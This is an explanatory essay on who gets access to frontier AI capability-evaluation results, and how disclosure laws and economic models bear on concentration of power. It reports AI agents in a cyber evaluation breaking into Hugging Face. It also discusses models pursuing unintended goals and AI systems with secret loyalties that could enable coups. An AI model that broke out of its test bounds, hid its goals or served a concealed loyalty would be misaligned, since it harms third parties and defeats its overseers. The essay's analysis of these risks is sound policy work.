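# Who should have access to frontier AI evaluation results, and how access shapes power

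## Evaluation results and who sees them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers, governments and outside organisations run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models available, mainly to learn about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation result is any information about the test, from the fact that it took place to the full record of what the model did. Companies rely partly on these results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. The choice of who gets to read them affects who can take part in decisions about AI or object to them.

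Much of this testing grew out of voluntary company policies. METR, which itself evaluates models, counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The dangers the policies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

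### One invented test, five levels of detail

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company network without human help. Its staff build forty simulated networks, each with planted weaknesses and one file that an intruder would want. Eight are hard, with defences like those of a large firm. The model gets a command line and ten two-hour attempts on each network, and a network counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The developer decided beforehand that a model needs extra protection before release if it solves at least half of the eight hard networks.

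Staff run the whole set on the bare model, which gives pre-mitigation results. They run it again on the version customers will get, which has been trained to refuse and has filters on its output, and this gives post-mitigation results. The bare model solves 24 networks, 3 of them hard. The customers' version solves 2, both easy. Because the bare model solved fewer than half of the eight hard networks, the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it.

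An outsider could learn about this test at any of five levels of detail:

1. That the test took place. This is little, but a person who knows that a result exists can ask for it. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, an article from 2025, describes the alternative: Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published any safety results, and in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing.
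2. The headline finding: the model does not reach the developer's cyber threshold. A reader can take this on trust or not.
3. The scores. Now the reader sees that the model came one hard network short of the threshold, and that the drop from 24 to 2 is the work of the safeguards. Anyone who steals the bare model, or finds a way round the safeguards, has the model that solved 24.
4. The method. An outside expert who learns of the two-hour limit can object that a real intruder would keep going. Seven of the policies in METR's survey include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model, and only a description of the method lets an outsider judge whether the developer did so.
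5. The tasks and transcripts, meaning the simulated networks and the step-by-step logs. A careful reader of the logs finds that on two of the five hard networks where the model failed, the target server had crashed and no intruder could have got in. Without those two, the model solved three out of six. That is half, and the model crosses the threshold.

The mistake in this example is in the logs, which are the most detailed material and also the most hazardous to publish, because they contain working attack steps against software that real firms use. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

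With less detail, even an expert may be unable to interpret the results. Transformer cites an independent analyst who read the biological-risk tests OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The tests were multiple-choice proxies, and the analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

When developers publish evaluation results, they usually do so in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests and safeguards. Cards differ a good deal in how much they contain. A card for the invented model might accurately report 2 networks out of 40 but leave out the 24. This is selective disclosure, in which a holder of results chooses which ones to show, or to whom. Some developers publish less flattering results too. METR's survey quotes OpenAI's statement that pre-mitigation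 versions of models like deep research, its research assistant, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### Recipients and their powers

The project staff who ran the test are closest to a result. They have all of it, although they will know about the crashed servers only if somebody reads the logs. The company's executives and board come next, and they decide on release, often from a summary that the staff wrote. Outside the company, the closest groups are independent evaluators, whom the developer neither employs nor directs, and then government testers. Legislators are further removed, and they need to know what models can do in order to write rules. Rival firms might learn about a danger in their own models, or how to catch up. Allied governments have networks that the model could attack, but they usually have no authority over a foreign developer.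 The public is the largest group and the furthest from the result.

Access to an evaluation result can include four separate powers. A recipient may be able to see the result at one of the five levels, and to check it by going through the logs or rerunning the test. It may also be free to speak about what it found, and able to act, for instance by delaying a release, demanding a safeguard or imposing a fine.

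People who have one of these powers often lack another. Executives can see evaluation results and act on them, but few of them check the results. A reader of a system card can see the results and speak about them but cannot check them. An employee who spots the crashed servers can see and check, but whether she can speak depends on the law. In California, a developer may not punish an employee responsible for addressing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not include journalists or the public among those recipients.

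We can use the four powers to define concentration of control fairly precisely. Control is concentrated when few people can make decisions about a model's training, use or release, and others cannot check or contest those decisions. This definition does not depend on how many people see the evaluation results. If a hundred legislators hear the headline finding in a closed briefing and may not discuss it, control remains about as concentrated as before. One evaluator who has the logs and is free to publish could make it much less concentrated, provided that someone with the power to act pays attention.

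Someone can also have the right to make a decision without controlling it in practice. The board in the example has formal authority over the release, but if it reads only "below threshold", the staff who chose those words have much of the real authority.

A disclosure design is a rule that sets who receives how much detail about a result, when they receive it, and what they may do with it. Tiered access is a design that gives different groups different levels of detail, or gives them results on different dates. For example, the public might see the scores while an evaluator reads the logs under a confidentiality agreement.

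### Access to the model, and models that stay inside

A person who reads the logs can find the crashed servers, but finding out what the model would do with ten hours instead of two requires running it. Access to the model therefore allows a stronger check than access to results, because the tester no longer depends on the developer's choice of tasks. It is also more dangerous than access to results, because anyone who can run the model without safeguards can use it to attack a real network. Customers can use the model with its safeguards on, but may never see how it scored without them.

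California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, but its definition of "deployment" excludes giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it. A developer can therefore give outside testers access to a model for months without having to publish a report.

Some of the most important results concern models that only the company uses. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests just before release come too late for several dangers. Before then, thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff use it for their own research. Testing can also do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

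METR also argues that very capable models might give the companies that build them immense power, and doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how the models are used. Such secrecy strongly concentrates control, because outsiders cannot contest the use of a model they do not know exists. The essay offers no data on how often this happens. METR grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection, and does not ask for full openness. It compares dangerous capabilities to unpatched software flaws, which responsible finders do not announce at once.

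### Disclosure duties in late 2026

Four laws directly concern evaluation results. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force as of December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European law works mainly through the regulator. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, states that duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, and that the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026 postponed rules for high-risk systems but left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

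Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause widespread harm, must evaluate them, search for weaknesses with adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. They must also tell firms that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. The only document Arab48 lists for publication is a summary of the training content, which is not an evaluation result.

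As Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not publicly named the developers that received the requests.

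Incident reports are a less certain channel. Herbosch (2026) judges in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Under Measure 4.1, quoted in METR's survey, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires signatories to say who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance on risk, and to give those people resources, including access to information.

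Martino Lena thinks that this kind of access still misses the developers' own decisions about what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. No rule compels developers to disclose these as decisions. The two-hour limit in the invented test is one example. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and place the most extensive duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each law requires these developers to publish, before or at release, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model contributes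 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries on internal use go to | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
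| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws defines "summary" or requires developers to publish scores, methods or transcripts, so the sentence "the model does not reach our cyber threshold" might well be enough. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years. The one real limit on selective disclosure is that a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey on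 the three laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The timing is weaker than the content, because the public report isn't due until release, no matter how long the company has known about a capability. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is quoted in Transformer as wanting companies to disclose capabilities closer to when they discover them, so that others have time to prepare.

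The public gets no report on models in internal use. Instead, the developer sends the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months. The agency must restrict who reads the summary, and public-records law does not cover it. In California the developer may set a different reasonable schedule on its own, but under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* the state office must agree to the change. The New York office may also share the summaries with other government bodies and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The results that bear most directly on concentration of control therefore reach only a few officials, who can do little with them. No provision in any of the three laws lets the agency test a model itself or block its use because of what a summary contains.

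Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid note-taking, require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and bind the auditor to confidentiality. The developer then publishes the audit report within 30 days, and both the public and state officials who request the report read the auditor's findings only after the developer has redacted them. The audit covers only compliance with the statute, including the developer's own safety framework, so an auditor could approve the paperwork for the invented test without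 noticing the crashed servers.

Results can also get out through employees. Of the three state laws compared in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, only New York's lacks whistleblower provisions.

No federal statute overrides these laws. The federal government reviews frontier models under Executive Order 14409, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined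 a rewrite that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but the full text has not appeared.

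## Formal models of withheld and disclosed information

Economists have studied for decades how people who hold information influence those who have the right to decide, mostly in companies, shops and courtrooms. Their formal models show what follows from assumptions about what people want and know. None of the models below comes with data on whether those assumptions hold for AI developers and regulators.

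### Why an uninformed board approves

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In the paper's model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and makes a proposal. The principal could be an AI developer's board, and the agent could be the staff who test and release its models. The options might be to release a model now, add filters first, or serve only a few customers. At the start, no one can tell the options apart, and at least one would be disastrous.

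The staff put effort into finding out what the options are worth. They learn everything with probability e and otherwise learn nothing. The board, which has other work to do, learns everything with probability E. The board's favourite option is worth B to it. The staff's favourite is worth αB to the board on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. There are three cases:

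1. The board is informed. It picks its own favourite, whatever the staff propose.
2. The board is uninformed and the staff are informed. The staff propose their favourite. The board could refuse, which is worth nothing, or pick another option blindly and risk the disaster. Approval is worth αB on average, so the board approves.
3. Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

The board's expected gain is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of its own enquiries. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the board picks its own favourite in 10% of decisions, approves the staff's proposal in 81% and does nothing in 9%. Even if nobody lies, the staff have real authority over about four in five decisions without having the right to make any of them.

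The board could investigate more, but it has less reason to when its staff are good. A small increase in its investigation, E, is worth (1 − αe)B per unit to the board, and this amount shrinks as the staff become more diligent (higher e) or more trusted (higher α). A board that oversees many matters also finds each enquiry more burdensome, so it approves more proposals that it would have rejected if it had understood them.

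Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a board that starts its enquiry when the proposal arrives and loses revenue while it investigates. Suppose α is 0.75 and the enquiry begins with a 10% chance per day of settling the question. If we ignore interest, their condition implies that the board approves without any enquiry whenever the product will be obsolete within 30 days. A developer that expects a rival's model soon is closer to that case than one with years of sales ahead.

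In this model, giving the board more information can weaken staff's initiative, because those who expect to be overruled have less reason to find things out. Staff may also withhold what they know if the board's preferred option would give them little of what they want, since they are then better off when the board knows less. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking improves behaviour. Capability evaluation seems to fit both descriptions, since deleting a bad result is plain wrongdoing, while thinking of a new way a model could be dangerous takes initiative.

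According to a footnote in the paper, the uninformed board approves everything only because even the staff's preferred proposal is at least as good for the board as doing nothing. If some proposals would do real harm, and the staff can prove which ones, the board can refuse to approve anything until it sees evidence that rules out the harm. A regulator with the right to refuse approval could therefore use it to get information, but the state agencies in California, New York and Illinois do not have that right.

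The model has only two parties, so it leaves out rival firms, the public and employees who talk to journalists. Real authority is also hard to measure. As Aghion and Tirole note, counting how often a boss overrules staff is misleading, since staff stop proposing things they expect the boss to reject. A board that never blocks a release might have no power, or it might have so much that staff never propose a release they expect it to block.

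### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives a well-known argument that people outside a company may not need the power to demand evidence. In its example, a seller offers closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and writes the true number.

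The same reasoning applies to a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer and all scores are equally likely. Suppose every developer stays silent, so outsiders estimate each one's score at the average, 0.5. Developers with scores above 0.5 do better by publishing. Those still silent then have scores from 0 to 0.5, which average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

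*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that, in its model, neither silence nor a vague statement can hide anything that matters, and it suggests a regulated firm facing a regulator as one application. If a developer can prove its exact score, it will make a vaguer statement only if outsiders then credit it with at least that score. But outsiders credit every developer that makes the same vague statement with the group's average score. That average can be at least as high as every member's score only if all the scores are equal, in which case the vague statement conceals no differences between them.

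Grossman concluded from this that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary if disclosure costs nothing, and that it may do harm if sellers protect themselves from lawsuits by publishing masses of irrelevant material. He also warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly and that readers should treat the policy conclusion with extreme caution. The warning seems more relevant to evaluation results than the conclusion does, because publishing the logs of a hacking test could help attackers. A developer with an excellent score might therefore have a good reason to keep the logs private, so outsiders cannot assume that a developer who withholds them scored badly.

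Milgrom points to another weak spot. His buyer can check both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know". He then considers a buyer who can take in only k of N observations. The seller reports the k best, and the buyer, who knows N, assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best three will average about 0.82, although all ten average 0.5. To correct for this, even roughly, a reader who sees only those three scores in a system card needs to know that there were ten tests.

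### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Milgrom suggested treating N as unknown to the buyer but left the idea for others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a simple version in which a firm's manager may or may not have information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. Investors cannot tell a manager who has no forecast from one who is hiding a bad forecast, so the bad forecast can stay hidden. Outsiders were in much the same position after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

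To work out how much a developer would hide, suppose it has run a safety test with probability q, and that all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The developer wants outsiders' estimate of its score to be as high as possible. Any score it publishes is true; Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, mentions audits as one possible guarantee. A developer that has run no test cannot prove that it hasn't, and stays silent.

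The developer will publish high scores and withhold those below some cutoff, t. A silent developer has either run no test, in which case its expected score is 1/2, or run one and scored below t, in which case its expected score is t/2. The first case has probability 1 − q and the second has probability qt. Outsiders therefore credit silence with

V = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

At the cutoff the developer must be indifferent between publishing t and receiving V, so V = t. Substituting t for V and multiplying out gives

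qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q.

For q = 0.5, this is (0.707 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.41. For q = 0.9, it is (0.316 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.24. The same formula gives the other values in this table.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | It withholds scores below | Chance that it is silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
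|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, silence becomes rarer and more suspicious. But even when 90% of developers test, one that scores 0 can stay silent and outsiders will estimate its score at 0.24. This hurts developers that have no result, because outsiders give them the same estimate although their expected score is 0.5.

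Now suppose the law requires every developer to state truthfully whether it has run the test, but not to publish the score. Outsiders then know which developers ran it, and for those developers q is 1. The cutoff falls to 0 and the argument about apples works again: outsiders assume the worst about any tested developer that withholds its score, so every developer with a better score publishes. Outsiders assume a score of 0.5 for a developer that hasn't run the test. In theory, then, disclosing only that a test took place, the least detailed of the five levels, is enough to get the scores published.

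In practice, someone must be able to catch a developer that denies having run a test, perhaps through its computing records or its employees. The duty must also cover every test, or the developer can announce ten and publish its best three without saying which ones they were. A developer could also avoid the duty by not testing. An untested model gets credit for 0.5, and testing costs money and yields 0.5 on average, so a developer might prefer not to know. The calculation leaves this out because it treats q as fixed. A duty to state that a test took place probably has to come with a duty to test.

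If a developer may redact a score for national security reasons, a missing score again has an innocent explanation, and the reasoning behind the 0.41 cutoff applies again. It would help to have an official who can read the original and confirm that the reason is genuine. Unravelling also depends on readers, because a developer loses nothing by withholding a score if customers and legislators never notice that it is missing. AI firms do report selectively, which would be hard to explain if everyone assumed that a missing score was the worst possible one.

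Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to be informed. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news crowds out the disclosure of good news. This makes sense if investors take silence to mean that there is nothing bad to report, since a firm then gains less by proving that it is doing well. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information out.

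### An honest report of a chosen test

A developer that publishes every result truthfully and in full can still influence a regulator's decision by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who picks the investigation and a judge who understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The following example replaces them with a developer and a regulator.

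In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 AI models are safe and the rest are unsafe, and both the regulator and the developer know this. The regulator wants to be right, so it approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. It designs the only test and must report the outcome.

- Without any test, the regulator's confidence is 30%, and it approves nothing.
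- With a perfect test, it approves the 30 safe models.
- With the developer's best test, all 30 safe models pass, and so do 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones, which is another 30. Sixty models pass. Half of them are safe, so the regulator is exactly 50% confident in each and approves all 60.

The regulator knows how the test works and reasons correctly, but the test doesn't make its decisions any more accurate. It is right about 30 of the 60 models it approves and all 40 it rejects, for a total of 70 out of 100, and it would have been right just as often if it had rejected every model without looking at the results. The regulator keeps formal authority, but the developer has most of the real authority because it chooses the test, not because it hides a result.

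A developer could approximate such a test through ordinary choices about method. In the invented network test, a two-hour limit lets every harmless model pass, along with some models that would have broken in after ten hours. The published scores would be accurate, and an independent evaluator who reran the test under the same rules would confirm them. To change the outcome, someone other than the developer must be able to set the rules or add a different test.

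No test could get more than 60 models approved. The regulator's confidence after the test must average out to the 30% it started with. Here it is 50% for 60% of the time and zero for the other 40%. For any higher approval standard, the developer's best approval rate is 30% divided by that standard. A regulator that demands 75% confidence approves at most 40 models, 10 of them unsafe. At 90%, it approves about 33, of which 3 are unsafe. A regulator can therefore limit the developer's advantage by raising its standard, without seeing more data. Robertson studies a judge who dislikes convicting the innocent more than she likes being right, which produces this kind of stricter standard. If the harm from a wrong approval is twice the benefit of a right decision, the required confidence is 75%.

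Kamenica and Gentzkow also explain why a yes-or-no decision encourages this kind of design. The developer gains by raising the regulator's confidence just past the threshold for approval. If the response were proportional, so that 30% confidence allowed a developer to serve 30% of the customers it wants and 50% confidence allowed 50%, the average share served would be 30% under every possible test, and the developer would have no reason to prefer a weak one. Staged release is a rough version of this proportional response, although a danger such as theft of the model doesn't grow in proportion to the number of customers.

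The result assumes that the developer cannot suppress or distort the outcome once it has chosen the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption fits drug trials, where companies must register the design before they enrol anyone. They add that the result still holds if the developer can hide outcomes but not invent them, provided the regulator knows which test it chose. A developer that is less able to bind itself can gain no more, so 60% is an upper limit.

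The limit can be far above what a less trusted developer would get. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose official report is sometimes replaced, without the audience knowing, by whatever the country's leader wants to say. If a developer can similarly overwrite the result of a safety test with a probability of at most 3 in 7, it can make the official test stricter and still win approval 60% of the time. Above 3 in 7, so many unsafe models pass that the regulator never reaches 50% confidence, even if the untouched test is perfect, and it approves nothing. A developer with a bad enough reputation would therefore gain by handing the test to an evaluator it cannot influence.

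The example also assumes that the developer knows a lot. It has to know the regulator's standard exactly, because a test designed to produce 50% confidence won't win approval from a regulator that requires 55%. Robertson likewise finds that his result depends on precise knowledge of the judge. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows from experience how many defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor does not. With frontier models, probably neither side knows what share is safe, and "safe" is not a simple yes or no. The 60% figure is best read as proof that honest reporting can coexist with a great deal of influence, not as an estimate of how much influence developers have.

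### Public results and private judgement

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, describe a case where, unlike in the models so far, publishing information leads the people who receive it to make worse decisions. For example, many hospitals might each be deciding how strongly to defend their networks against attackers who use a new AI model. Each hospital wants its defences to match the real danger, but it also wants to stay close to what other hospitals do, because none wants to be the one that spent too much or too little. Each has its own estimate of the danger, and all of them see the same published evaluation result.

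A hospital has reason to follow the published result both because it contains information about the danger and because it helps predict what the other hospitals will do, since they have all read it. The second reason leads every hospital to give the result more weight than its accuracy justifies, so if it is wrong, they all go wrong together.

The size of the effect depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let P be the precision of the published result, S the precision of each hospital's own estimate, and r, between 0 and 1, the weight that hospitals place on matching one another. A hospital that cared only about the real danger would give the published result a weight of P / (P + S). In Morris and Shin's model, the weight is P / (P + (1 − r)S).

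When r = 0.75 and S = 1, the average squared error of the hospitals' decisions is 1 if no result is published. Publishing a result with a precision of 1/8 raises the error to 1.33, because the hospitals give the result a weight of 1/3 when a weight of 1/9 would minimize the error. The error returns to 1 at a precision of 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at a precision of 1.

Many readers took the paper as an argument against openness, especially openness by central banks. Svensson replied in 2006 that the paper's formula supports openness. A small improvement in the published result does harm only if r is above 1/2 and P is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)S. That expression never exceeds S/8, so the improvement can do harm only if the published information is less than an eighth as precise as what each person already knows. He also showed that if public information is at least as precise as private information,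 publishing it is better than publishing nothing, whatever the value of r.

Svensson's reply seems even stronger for evaluation results than for central bank announcements. A hospital knows very little about a new frontier model before somebody publishes a test, so its own estimate is poor and the published result doesn't have to be very precise to help. A published result is most likely to mislead when it is a vague headline finding and reaches experts who already have better information. Publishing the scores and method too would make the public signal more precise, which in this model is usually a better remedy than withholding the result.

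Morris and Shin's model applies only partly to AI evaluation results. It assumes that the published signal is noisy but honest, whereas a developer may have chosen which results to publish. It also assumes that matching others helps the hospital that does it but adds nothing to total welfare. If common defences made all hospitals safer, the case for publication would be stronger. Nobody in the model can use the information to attack a hospital, so it does not cover information hazards.

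Their model also allows only two choices, telling everyone or telling no one. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that researchers have studied whether, what and how to disclose but have neglected the choice of audience. For evaluation results, that choice is often the main one, because a developer or government can give the logs to a few evaluators, the scores to officials and only the headline result to the public.

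## Arguments for opening results and for restricting them

People who want evaluation results shared widely worry mainly that a few insiders will otherwise make decisions that affect everyone. People who want them restricted worry about what attackers, rivals and hostile states might do with them. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, describe a similar split over access to the models themselves and think both sides have legitimate concerns. The two sides conflict less over evaluation results than they might seem to, because many of their reasons apply to only some of the five levels of detail.

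### The argument from concentration

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for openness in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The reasoning also fits any lesser capability that gives its holder a large advantage, and it has four premises:

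1. A small group is the first to learn that a model has such a capability.
2. Other people would try to restrain the group if they knew.
3. They will not find out in time unless someone discloses the result.
4. The group can use its lead to settle important decisions before anyone else can object.

If all four are true, secrecy lets the group control decisions that others would have contested, and disclosure could reduce that control.

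Kokotajlo guessed that frontier capabilities typically exist for three to nine months before developers announce them publicly. He expects AGI developers to wait longer because they will fear a public backlash, tougher competition and a forced shutdown. A company whose AI does much of its research also needs fewer employees, so fewer people might leak information. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. In his forecast, a few dozen people check whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously.

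The argument holds even if no one has bad intentions. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that the group sincerely trusts a system it shouldn't trust. Even if the system does what it is told, decent people may be tempted to misuse it. For example, leaders who fear a trial over their earlier recklessness might ask their AI how to avoid one.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a lead in AI could give people political power. People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can fail if too many refuse. AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or have a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. Alternatively, a few people might have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

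### Objections to the premises

Insiders who hold evaluation results may not know everything their models can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by AI scientists from several countries, calls the science of capability evaluation nascent and notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still considers the science not fully mature. Insiders can neither exploit nor guard against a capability they have overlooked. This weakens the argument about power but gives another reason for openness, since more readers find more mistakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators who see a company's internal results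 and methods can expose its blind spots and badly set thresholds.

People who learn of a result may be unable to do anything about it. The agencies that receive summaries about internal models under the three state laws cannot block a model's use. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same few people would still make the decisions, although more people would take part in the discussion beforehand. But employees can refuse to work on a project, customers can leave, hospitals can strengthen their networks, and legislators can vote to create powers they lack. Most of these responses take months, so an early summary may be more useful than a detailed report published when the product is released.

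Publication can also give people who already suspect something evidence to persuade others. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a more credible source confirms it. A legislator seeking a hearing, for example, has a better case with a published score than with a rumour.

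A lack of expertise seems harder to overcome. According to Asawa and Gonzalez, almost everyone who understands frontier models well works for a company that builds them, so policymakers depend on the firms they are supposed to regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power to do their own frontier research. Without such institutions, a legislature that receives a score may have to ask the developer what it means.

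Another objection is that rivals and leaks will end the secrecy anyway. A second commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubts that progress towards AGI could stay very secret, since everyone in the field knows which problems come next. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) suggests that military secrets may leak faster when the leader is further ahead.

A close rival reduces the benefit of mandatory disclosure but does not remove it. Suppose a company keeps a capability secret for six months and its nearest rival is four months behind. For four months, the company alone has the capability and outsiders don't know about it. If the rival is eight months behind, this period lasts the full six months. A duty to disclose after one month would shorten the period to one month in both cases, a reduction of three months with the closer rival and five with the more distant one.

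It is hard to know which of these cases is closer to reality. Outsiders can compare leading developers with each other and with open models that anyone can download, but they mostly have to use released models, so they can't measure how far ahead a company is with a model it hasn't announced. That lead might grow while the model is secret if the company uses it to speed up its research.

Leaks may not reach the people who could lawfully restrain the group. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps the result from domestic critics. A rival that catches up limits what the leader can do. But if both companies are secretive, two small groups hold the capability and the public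 still has no say.

The argument for opening results to prevent concentration of power depends most on whether a lead of several months can be decisive. A model somewhat better than its rivals at finding software flaws probably wouldn't allow its owner to override a government. A model that automates most AI research might, because the owner could keep extending its lead. The argument is therefore much stronger for results about automated research or overwhelming offensive abilities than for most of the results in a system card.

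### Whether disclosure would speed up a race

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. A commenter on his essay describes how disclosure could lead to this by pointing rivals towards the right line of research, helping them raise very large investments and, if it includes access to the model, letting them train their own models on its output. Bostrom, discussing the atomic bomb, makes the related point that showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in building it.

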